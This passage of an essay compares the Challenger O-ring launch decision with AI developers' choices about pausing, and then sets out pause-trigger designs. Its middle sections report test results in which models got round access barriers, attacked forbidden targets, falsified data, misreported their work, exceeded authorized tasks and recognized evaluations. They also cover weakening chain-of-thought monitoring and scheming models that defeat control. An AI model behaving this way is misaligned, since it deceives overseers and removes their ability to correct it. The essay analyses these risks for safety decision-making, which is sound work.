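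A change in seal testing may also have contributed to the damage. From February 1984, crews tested the seals with air at a higher pressure, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. Field joints were damaged on one of the eight recovered flights before the change and on six of the fifteen after it. The cold still mattered, because after the change all four cold flights had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warmer flights.

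The last column of the table comes from a model that the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published in 1989. A University of Waterloo teaching sheet uses their paper to warn students against judging a trend from only part of the data. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with some measured quantity, to the 23 flights. If p is the chance that the first ring in a given joint suffers damage and T is the temperature in °F, the fitted equation is

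log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

At 70°F the right-hand side of the equation is −3.007, so the odds are about 0.05 to 1 and p is about 5 per cent. At 31°F it is 1.501, so the odds are about 4.5 to 1 and p is about 82 per cent. The model therefore predicts damage to about five of the six primary O-rings on a flight at 31°F, compared with fewer than one damaged ring every three flights at 70°F.

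Ring damage could destroy a shuttle only if gas also got past the first ring and the second ring failed. The statisticians included the probabilities of these later steps, and estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13 per cent. Waiting for 60°F would have lowered their estimate to about 2 per cent.

These estimates are very uncertain, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier flight. The usual 95 per cent interval for the 82 per cent chance of damage runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. When the statisticians allowed for uncertainty in the chance of catastrophe, they got an average of at least 16 per cent and a median of at least 13 per cent. Nobody could have proved that evening that the joint would fail, but even the bottom of the interval for damage is more than three times the estimate for a flight at 70°F.

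Thiokol's limit of 53°F was the temperature of the coldest flight a shuttle had survived, and that flight had produced the worst soot. Tests hadn't shown the temperature to be safe. In laboratory tests after the accident, rings squeezed as tightly as those in the failed joint sealed cleanly every time only once the temperature reached 55°F. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that the data weren't conclusive but were "going in the wrong direction", which was a fair summary.

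### Why the managers launched anyway

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and Marshall's pressure on its supplier, Thiokol. It concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also devoted a chapter to the strain of an ambitious flight schedule. Mason denied that the Marshall managers' remarks had much effect on him, but Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed.

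Schedule pressure can't fully explain why NASA resisted a delay for cold, because it had postponed the launch that same day for wind, apparently without objection. One difference was that the wind limits were already in writing.

Lund's testimony suggests a more specific cause. Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the motor would fail. Lund said he noticed the switch only days later, and Boisjoly described the same reversal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved that the motor would fail, because earlier flights with damaged seals had survived. The Commission criticized NASA for making a contractor prove that a launch was unsafe, but that criticism concerned another company, Rockwell, and ice on the launch pad.

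The switch in the burden of proof matters because the evidence was too weak for engineers to prove that the launch would fail or for managers to prove that it was safe. For example, neither could be proved if the true chance of disaster was around one in eight. Whichever side has to supply the proof therefore loses the argument, and the group has usually settled which side that is before anyone looks at the data.

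In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan thought that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. She traced the problem to years of decisions that had each made a little more damage seem normal, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses the book for people who manage safety.

The flight history supports her. Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings, yet NASA kept flying the shuttle after gas burned one on the second flight, in 1981. After more erosion in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring and showed in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA accepted the damage on the basis of that 0.005-inch margin. In July 1985, after a flight on which the backup ring had also eroded, NASA placed a formal constraint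 on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row without Aldrich or Moore knowing. Boisjoly warned that year, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that Thiokol risked "losing a flight along with all the launch pad facilities".

Vaughan's account explains why experienced managers thought the evidence looked ordinary, but it explains less well what happened inside Thiokol, where the engineers found the evidence alarming and their managers agreed with them until 10.30 that evening. The two explanations also call for different remedies. A better meeting might have stopped the launch if the main problem was pressure that evening, but if the standard had been slipping for years, the better remedy is to make it hard to relax a limit after each flight that returns safely.

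Edward Tufte, who writes about the display of data, put much of the blame on the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997) he argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion, but that none of their charts plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues replied in 2002 that he had misunderstood the engineers' argument, which rested on how slowly cold rubber springs back. They added that the engineers didn't have the temperature records for every flight that his graph needed, and that the graph mixed air temperatures with O-ring temperatures.

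Tufte is right that the graph would have answered the point about the 75°F launch, but it is much less clear that the graph would have changed the decision. The managers could have correctly replied that no flight had tested a temperature below 53°F. Slides titled *Challenger* quote the writer David Epstein's opinion that NASA relied too much on quantitative analysis, while IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that it resisted estimating probabilities. Both can be true, because Marshall's managers asked Boisjoly for numbers although NASA was not used to working with uncertain ones. A committee of the National Academies later used the O-rings as an example of how trend analysis and risk estimates could have helped.

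### What a different procedure could have changed

NASA already had written launch limits, and they strongly affected what people did. The wind limits had stopped the launch that day. The limits on sea conditions where the boosters came down were only advisory, but they required a discussion, so Mulloy phoned Aldrich about parachutes late at night. He didn't call Aldrich about the O-rings because, he explained, nobody had broken a launch rule.

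There was also a written temperature limit. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that it was an air temperature of 31°F, so the launch at 36°F was within it. The limit did harm because it let managers treat a dangerous launch as within the rules. A limit of 53°F at the joint would probably have stopped the launch if someone had written it after the January 1985 flight and Mulloy couldn't have waived it alone. The later discussion of pause triggers covers how to design such limits for AI.

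NASA already had something close to a default of no launch during a dispute, but it didn't prevent the launch. Hardy said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's recommendation, which by the usual practice should have settled the matter. The pressure then shifted to changing the recommendation, and four managers reversed it in half an hour, formally ending the dispute. A stronger default would prevent a launch until the people who raised the objection had withdrawn it. If someone had asked Boisjoly and Thompson by name, they would have said they had not withdrawn theirs.

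The question also has to require a yes or no answer. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA it couldn't assure that it was safe to launch with ice on the pad. The managers didn't take this as an objection, and the Commission agreed that the advice was ambiguous. Safety researchers at an AI developer are likely to speak just as carefully, so whoever chairs the meeting should ask each of them whether to go ahead and record a yes or no.

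At 5.45 Lovingood proposed taking the concern to the top, but Reinartz was able to block this on his own judgement. A rule that any contractor's advice against launching goes straight to the programme manager would have left him no choice. Thomas, the launch director, and Lucas both testified that they would have changed their minds if they had known more. People say this after a disaster whether or not it is true, but Thomas had less reason than Mulloy to defend the joint, because he hadn't spent years approving it. McDonald knew about the dispute and was at the launch site, but he had no recognized way to stop the countdown himself. NASA faced the problem of blocked warnings again with the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

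### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The O-rings had a known weakness, and engineers could track it by the temperature of the joint. The exact sequence of the failure was less certain, and the U.S. House committee that investigated gave only a "probable cause" because the evidence of how gas got through the joint was incomplete. But an engineer could chill an O-ring, squeeze it and time its recovery. Nobody can run an equivalent test on a model's goals, and AI developers have no single measurement like joint temperature that reliably tracks the danger. A rule as simple as a 53°F minimum is therefore much harder to write for alignment than for a specific capability that a test can measure.

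Engineers could also take the boosters apart after each flight and look at the soot. The rings behaved the same way whether or not anyone was going to inspect them, whereas an AI model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it would elsewhere. Thiokol's engineers had data from 23 flights of nearly the same design, a physical mechanism and visible damage, and their managers still called the evidence inconclusive. A developer that requires stronger evidence than this from its safety staff before pausing is unlikely to get it in time.

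Waiting was also a much better option for NASA. The Florida air would have warmed up by itself, and Thiokol's first suggestion was a delay of a few hours. Pausing the training of an AI model doesn't make the model safer unless researchers use the time to learn something, and they may not know how long that will take. NASA's managers worried about their schedule, but nobody else was about to launch the same shuttle, whereas an AI developer's competitors may keep going during a pause.

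## What alignment evidence looks like when a decision is due

An AI developer can't test a model's goals the way Thiokol tested its O-rings, so its leaders must rely on less direct evidence. They will usually have test scores, auditors' reports, samples of the model's written reasoning, some findings about its internal activity, and a record of what it has done wrong in use. All of this evidence could look good and still mislead them.

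### Tests and audits

A behavioural test puts a model in an invented situation and counts how often the model does something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's abilities and risks, reports several of these tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached.

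In one test, the model meets a barrier during a task, such as an access-denied message, and testers check whether it tries to get round it. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. In another test, which OpenAI designed after the Hugging Face attack, the model works on extremely hard hacking challenges with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

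Tests like these are useful for comparing one model with the next and for noticing when an old fault returns, but they can't find faults that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI acknowledged this, and on 9 September it expanded the card's warning that a clean result in a few settings doesn't show that a model is reliable in others.

The AI newsletter Transformer quotes another worry from Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. When particular misbehaviours drop from a high rate to almost zero in one model generation, he suspects that the developer has patched those behaviours and left the underlying drives alone. OpenAI says that it built several of the tests after training and didn't train Astra on imitations of the forbidden-target test, though it did penalize cheating on other tasks. So the company probably didn't train Astra to pass these tests. Greenblatt could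 still be right, because a model may learn only which kinds of cheating its trainers notice.

An alignment audit is more open-ended. Outside testers, or another AI model acting as the investigator, try one scenario after another and change their approach when the model refuses or sounds suspicious. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

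OpenAI's own test found no attacks in a scenario similar to AISI's, and a small change to the instructions cut the rate from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent. One score from one set-up therefore can't support a strong conclusion.

### When the model recognizes the test

AISI couldn't say what its result meant for the real world, because Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing real is at stake, the result is less alarming. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before exceeding their authorized scope.

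Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had the opposite difficulty of interpreting good behaviour. It had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 per cent of samples, compared with 28 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Because of this high awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

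Apollo meant that a low rate in its tests can't reassure anyone much. Transformer took this to mean that the tests were somewhat useless, which goes a little too far, because Apollo didn't say that nobody could judge Astra.

The effect of evaluation awareness is also less predictable than it sounds. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about how they will be graded. To the researchers' surprise, these models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. That is a good reason to keep using tests to rank models, but weaker support for trusting the absolute rates they measure, especially for serious misbehaviour, which a misaligned model would have more reason to hide.

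### Written reasoning and internal activity

Current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A second model, the monitor, can read it and flag signs of cheating. This helps because actions alone are often ambiguous. A model that deliberately does a safety experiment badly produces the same poor result as one that isn't good enough to do it well, and the written reasoning may be the only way to tell them apart. According to Transformer, investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on the agents' reasoning to work out what had happened.

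The text may be incomplete, though. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did, and that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed on purpose. AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra does so and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall.

Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity, doesn't depend on what the model writes down. OpenAI lists this kind of monitoring as one possible substitute if written reasoning becomes less useful. But it is hard to validate, because researchers testing a deception detector need models that deceive in the way they fear, and a model built to deceive may differ from one that became deceptive by itself. An alarming result from interpretability is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but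 a clean result gives only limited reassurance that the model isn't deceptive.

### Incidents and simulated use

Real incidents leave no doubt about whether the situation was realistic, but this evidence comes late, and somebody has to notice it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions that OpenAI found more than 50 cases of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the company was still reviewing what its newer models had done in testing and thought it might find more. A developer that knows of only a few incidents may not have finished looking for them.

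OpenAI also tries to predict incidents. It took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, removed the last step of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each redo it. Another model simulated the computer systems' responses, and a monitor rated what Astra and Sol did from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Level 4 means the behaviour is part of a broader misaligned plan. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at level 3 and Sol 73 times, and it flagged neither at level 4.

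The simulation is more realistic than an invented scenario. When a judge model was asked to pick the genuine record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 43 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even so, Astra showed awareness of the test in 9.6 per cent of tasks and Sol in 2.8 per cent. Excluding the tasks where either model showed awareness didn't shrink the gap between them in level-3 flags, but that check misses any awareness a model doesn't write down.

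OpenAI judged misalignment here by reading the models' chains of thought, which it says became less informative with Astra. The fall from 73 flags to 34 may therefore be partly due to the monitor missing more misalignment.

### How much one result should change anyone's mind

Suppose a developer's leaders think there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. They have a test that flags 60 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of aligned ones. Out of 100 such models, 20 are misaligned, and the test flags 12 of those along with 8 of the 80 aligned ones. Of the 20 flagged models, 12 are misaligned, so a flag should raise the leaders' estimate to 60 per cent. Of the 80 models that pass, 8 are misaligned, so a pass should lower it to 10 per cent.

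Now suppose that misaligned models often recognize the test and behave well, so the test catches only 15 per cent of them. It flags 3 of the 20 misaligned models and still flags 8 of the 80 aligned ones, so the risk after a flag is 3 in 11, or about 27 per cent. After a pass, the risk is 17 in 89, or about 19 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent the leaders started with.

Recognition can also cause false alarms when an aligned model realizes that the scenario isn't real and acts carelessly, as Astra may have done in AISI's simulation. The last row of the table assumes that the test flags 30 per cent of aligned models for this reason.

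| Situation | Misaligned models flagged | Aligned models flagged | Risk after a pass | Risk after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test works as designed | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Misaligned models recognize it and behave | 15% | 10% | 19% | 27% |
| Aligned models recognize it and get careless | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |

The general rule is easier to state in odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if misaligned ÷ chance of this result if aligned)

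For a pass, the ratio in brackets is 0.40 ÷ 0.90, or 0.44, when the test works, and 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or 0.94, when misaligned models recognize it. Evidence is ambiguous when this ratio is close to 1. Repeating the weakened test helps little. Ten passes in a row would lower the risk only to about 12 per cent, which is higher than the risk after a single pass on the working test. Even that figure assumes the ten tests fail independently, but a model that recognizes one of them will probably recognize the rest.

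People who enter the meeting with different estimates of the risk will leave with different estimates, even if they all reason correctly. After a flag on the working test, a colleague who had put the risk at 2 per cent should raise that estimate to about 11 per cent, while the others should raise theirs to 60 per cent. Whether either figure justifies stopping depends on the downsides of a pause, which the next section covers.

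All these numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real detection rate of any alignment test, because measuring it would require models that researchers knew to be dangerously misaligned.

### What "low" means

Developers have to summarize this evidence for boards and officials, and they often reduce it to a word or two. OpenAI called the prevalence of misbehaviour in its Codex simulation "very low", which is fair for 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.063 per cent. At that rate, though, a million tasks would produce about 630. The simulation produced no flags at level 4, but the true rate could still be above zero. A common rule of thumb is that if something hasn't happened in n independent tries, its rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95 per cent confidence. For 54,218 tasks, that is about one in 18,000, or 55 in a million, even if the simulation were perfect and the monitor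 missed nothing.

OpenAI has a clearer method for biological weapons. For each of four tests of laboratory skill, it sets an indicative score based on the performance of human experts. It counts the model's refusals as successes so that safety training can't make the model look less able than it is. Astra exceeded the indicative score on three of the four tests. OpenAI thought two of the tests might no longer be informative, but it treated the model as "High" capability as a precaution. So it had decided in advance to err on the side of caution when the results were mixed. Alignment is harder to score this way because there are no human experts whose results could serve as the baseline.

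METR could agree with Anthropic's August risk report that catastrophic risk was low and still think the models might have crossed an early warning threshold, because a model can pose little risk for different reasons. Its aims may be good, it may be unable to do serious harm, or staff may be well placed to catch it. A low rating based on inability no longer holds once capabilities jump, and one based on monitoring becomes less reliable if monitoring weakens. A board should ask for the estimated probability and the reason for it, because the word "low" alone doesn't show how long the rating will hold or whether it means one chance in a thousand or one in twenty.

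### Greenblatt's argument about safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In early 2025 Greenblatt argued that developers probably won't have convincing safety cases when they need them. He meant strict, high-assurance cases that others could audit and that might show a company's activities carry less than about a 0.25 per cent chance of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20 per cent chance of making such a case if, within four years, they build and use AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work.

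Part of the argument is that a company would have to protect a model that powerful from theft by the most capable states, even in their highest-priority operations, and he doubted that any company could do so in four years. The rest concerns scheming, where a model hides its aims until it can act on them. He thought there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that the model's design, the experiments and its behaviour would all look favourable, and even then his estimate of scheming might only fall to about 3 per cent. The company would still need evidence favouring safety by about 13 to 1 to reach 0.25 per cent. It might get this from control, meaning safeguards that hold even if the model is scheming. But he thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that a tenfold reduction from control would require unacceptable sacrifices from the company.

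AI labour could help with the safety work. On optimistic assumptions, Greenblatt estimated that earlier models would add about six years' worth of research before the critical system arrived. About five of those years would come from models that speed up research tenfold, and the company would first need good evidence that those models weren't sabotaging the work.

His figures are personal judgements, and he says that estimates of scheming depend heavily on a person's starting point, as in the example of the two colleagues. A bar of 0.25 per cent is also very strict. He considered looser bars and thought a case for 5 per cent was more realistic, though the problem of theft would remain. A developer might instead argue for something narrower, such as one model doing closely monitored internal research for a month. That seems much more achievable, but the total risk across a series of such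 cases would still have to be acceptable.

The sharper disagreement is over what to do without a safety case. Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead anyway, and thinks the more responsible ones probably should, because a company that stops alone can no longer use its models to reduce the risk from the others. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) agrees that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. But he expects that auditors would approve unsafe models under pressure to let companies continue. He thinks waiting for a safety case to fail risks slowing down too late, so he wants restrictions now, such as a six-month wait before new models may help with AI research.

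Greenblatt and Westover disagree less than they seem to, because Greenblatt objects to a company pausing alone, while Westover wants regulation that binds every American developer. Neither gives a company acting alone much reason to hope that the evidence will settle the question. Its leaders should expect to decide while the risk, as far as they can tell, is between 5 and 30 per cent.

### The two Astra decisions of September 2026

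OpenAI had to make this kind of decision twice in one month. Its *Safety overview* (2026) gives a short case for releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra did better than Sol on the alignment tests and received about half as many serious flags in the simulation. OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor, but said most of the worrying results came from tests in which staff had told the model to evade monitoring. It also regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer, and it extended monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools.

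The weakest point in OpenAI's case is that these two layers aren't independent. Its confidence in Astra's alignment comes from tests, and reading the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether a good score is genuine. When that reasoning becomes less informative, the evidence for alignment gets weaker too. Transformer quotes Tomek Korbak, who works on safety at OpenAI, calling himself "deeply worried" about the trend and saying that this kind of monitoring currently has no good substitute. The Stack reports that about a day before OpenAI announced the rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

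The best argument for releasing Astra is that customers were already using Sol, the model it replaced, and Sol did worse on most of the alignment tests. Keeping Astra back therefore wouldn't obviously have made them safer. But Astra can do much more damage than Sol if its alignment fails.

Near the end of the month, OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at completing tasks without stopping short. The two changes may be connected, because a model that has learned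 to push through obstacles will also push through some that it should respect.

GPT-6.1 scored worse than the previous model, which is easy to see and act on. GPT-6's scores had improved but become harder to trust, a problem that doesn't push any single score below a threshold. By the arithmetic above, that can matter as much as a worse score. OpenAI probably also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1, since it was already selling GPT-6 Astra. The decision covered only the release, and Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep using the same underlying model for later versions.

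The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional projects. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reviews its system card. OpenAI found that the model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is similar to one of the complaints against GPT-6.1. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and monitoring its reasoning had become less reliable in some tests. OpenAI rated its ability to help build better AI "High", the first time it had given that rating to a model it released.

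At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki had promised that OpenAI wouldn't accept a loss of monitoring ability beyond a certain level and would hold off on scaling until it regained enough confidence. Transformer pointed out that nobody knew what that level was. The GPT-6.2 card compares the model with GPT-6 Astra, which was already harder to monitor than Sol. If OpenAI keeps measuring each model against the last one, its monitoring could get worse for several generations without any single decline looking large enough to stop for.

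## Designing pause triggers in advance

A pause trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that starts a pause, which is a deliberate halt to a named activity until a stated condition is met. OpenAI promised to hold off on scaling if it lost too much of its ability to monitor its models, but did not say how much was too much. A pause trigger would specify that level. NASA's written wind limits were pause triggers, and NASA called off the Challenger launch attempt on 27 January 1986 without an argument because the wind exceeded them.

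### What a trigger has to settle

A complete trigger specifies an indicator (what people measure), a threshold (the value that counts as too high), the people who read the indicator, the activity that stops, the length of the stop, and the condition that ends it. If any of these is missing, people will have to argue about it during a crisis.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a small trigger that OpenAI was using by August. Software inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity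 if they can't. Even if everything works, a dangerous run can therefore continue for about an hour after the software first flags a problem. The checks add an estimated 20 per cent to the computing that the monitored work needs.

The default in OpenAI's rule matters more than the half-hour deadline. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove the danger. Guidelines that OpenAI published in late September address the risk that nobody is watching the run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company proposed priority alerts that would page a person on call and could pause the run automatically.

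Larger pauses need a longer list of activities to stop. *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls for a developer whose model fails a set of danger tests to stop training that model and similar ones, hold back their release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. The proposal doesn't define "similar" or set the threshold for pausing, which Alaga and Schuett call one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that developers should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but broad agreement is easy to get when each respondent can decide what "sufficiently" means.

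### How much risk should start a pause

Decision theory offers a way to turn "sufficiently" into a number. Suppose a needless pause costs C, and a miss (carrying on when a pause would have prevented disaster) costs L. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Pausing wastes C if the model is safe, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Carrying on loses L if the model is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × L. Pausing is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

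p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless pause, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent.

The leaders in the earlier example thought there was a 20 per cent chance that their new model was dangerously misaligned. A pass on their test lowered this to 10 per cent and a flag raised it to 60. Both figures are far above 2 per cent, so the leaders should pause whichever result they get. In effect the pause has already started, and the company should ask what would end it. Four passes in a row on the working test would bring the risk below 2 per cent, if the results were independent. On the weakened test, which misaligned models usually recognize, it would take 45 passes.

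Other cost ratios give other answers. The table keeps the starting estimate of 20 per cent.

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of a needless pause | Pause if the risk exceeds | Test that works as designed | Test that misaligned models recognize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Carry on either way | Carry on either way |
| 1 | 50% | Pause only after a flag | Carry on either way |
| 5 | 17% | Pause only after a flag | Pause either way |
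| 10 | 9% | Pause either way | Pause either way |
| 50 | 2% | Pause either way | Pause either way |

The working test can change the decision only if a miss costs between about two-thirds and nine times as much as a needless pause. For the weakened test, the range shrinks to between about 2.7 and 4.2 times, so a developer would fall within it only by luck. The starting estimate of risk matters just as much. For the colleague who put the risk at 2 per cent, a pass lowers it to 0.9 per cent and a flag raises it to 11 per cent. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless pause, that colleague would pause only after a flag, while everyone else in the room would pause whatever the result.

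The formula fails at extreme values. Someone who counts human extinction as the loss might put L at millions of times C, and then no evidence could justify continuing. This happens because the formula assumes that a pause removes the danger, which a pause alone doesn't do. Suppose instead that a month's pause costs 1 unit, a disaster costs 50, and each month of work on the model halves the remaining risk. The first month lowers the risk from 20 per cent to 10, which saves 5 units of expected loss. The next two months save 2.5 and 1.25. A fourth would save only about 0.6, less than it costs, so the company should resume after three months, at a risk of 2.5 per cent. If a month's work removes less than a tenth of the risk, even the first month saves less than it costs.

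Two people can agree that the risk is 20 per cent and still disagree about pausing, because one expects researchers to use the time well and the other expects rivals to gain from it. Greenblatt's doubts about a company pausing alone are about rivals. More alignment tests won't settle this disagreement. To judge whether a pause would be worthwhile, a developer should work out beforehand what its researchers would do in the first month.

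Halting one run for an hour costs far less than halting all training for a month, so a much weaker suspicion justifies it. A sensible developer would have several triggers. Weak evidence would start a short stop, and the developer would use the findings from that stop to decide whether to start a longer one.

### Looking at the data again and again

In a critical period a developer will check its indicators weekly or daily, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. They usually count a difference between a treatment and a placebo as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If they look once, at the end of the trial, a useless treatment has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work. If they look five times as the results accumulate, and stop at the first look that meets the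 5 per cent standard, the chance rises to about 14 per cent. It would be 23 per cent if each look used only new patients, but successive looks share much of their data.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a correction for checking a clinical trial's data repeatedly. It requires very strong evidence at the early checks and relaxes the standard towards the end, keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

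| Look | Chance of a false alarm by now, using 5% every time | O'Brien–Fleming standard for this look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.1% |

This boundary suits a trial in which stopping early for a benefit that doesn't exist would mislead doctors for years. For an AI developer, failing to stop early is a worse mistake than stopping unnecessarily, but this boundary would make it almost impossible to stop in the first weeks, before the suspect model has contributed much to its successor. Trial committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping when a treatment seems harmful than when it seems to work, which is a better precedent for AI developers.

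The cost threshold uses the current probability of danger, so it needs no correction for repeated looks at the evidence if that probability accounts for every result, including the clean ones. People in a crisis are unlikely to keep such a complete record, though. They are likely to remember one alarm and forget thirty quiet days, or to keep testing until they get the result they want. A misaligned model that the working test catches 60 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of passing at least one of five independent runs. The trigger should therefore state how many tests will be run and that every result counts.

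Clinical trials are also a good model for deciding who reads the indicator. In many large trials, an independent committee sees the results as they come in, while the doctors treating the patients and the company selling the drug do not. At an AI developer, the team that trained the model usually sees the results first.

### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have the best-known automatic triggers. American exchanges introduced circuit breakers after share prices fell more than a fifth in one day in October 1987. Under the current rules, falls of 7 and 13 per cent in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close each halt trading for 15 minutes, unless the market is about to close. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. The 7 per cent trigger fired four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and an industry working group later judged that the halts had calmed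 the market without doing harm.

China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. Both triggers fired on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the system, blaming what economists call the magnet effect, in which traders who see a halt coming sell faster to get out before it. The two thresholds were also so close together that the index reached the second within minutes of trading resuming.

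A research team that sees its indicator nearing the threshold has the same reason to hurry. It might start a big training run early, or move a new model into more of the company's internal tools before the pause. If the rule also covers work already under way, the team has much less to gain by rushing. China's experience is also a reason to set the threshold outside the range of ordinary bad days, since a trigger that halts work twice in its first week is unlikely to be kept.

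Exchanges have some advantages that an AI developer lacks. Everyone can see the index, a halt stops all the sellers at once, and trading resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. A fixed time limit works for a panic, which may pass by itself, but it would be a bad way to end a pause over a suspect model, because waiting does not resolve the concern.

### The designs on offer

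Proposals for pacing AI differ most in their triggers. Some depend on evidence about the danger, while others use a date or an amount of computing that anyone can check.

| Design | What starts the stop | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A model reaches a named dangerous capability | Release, and development if necessary | The promised safeguards are in place |
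| Coordinated pausing | Any participating company's model fails danger tests | Work on similar models at all of them | The companies meet agreed safety thresholds |
| Safety case before training | The hold is standing | The training run | Reviewers accept the case |
| Capability limit | Models reach an agreed level of ability | Progress beyond that level | Developers show adequate safeguards |
| Waiting period | A new model finishes training | Its use in building later models | The period runs out |
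| Cap on research computing | The cap applies continuously | Research above the cap | The government raises the cap |
| Pause for a convention | Experts declare that a threshold has passed | All frontier development | A month goes by, unless delegates extend it |

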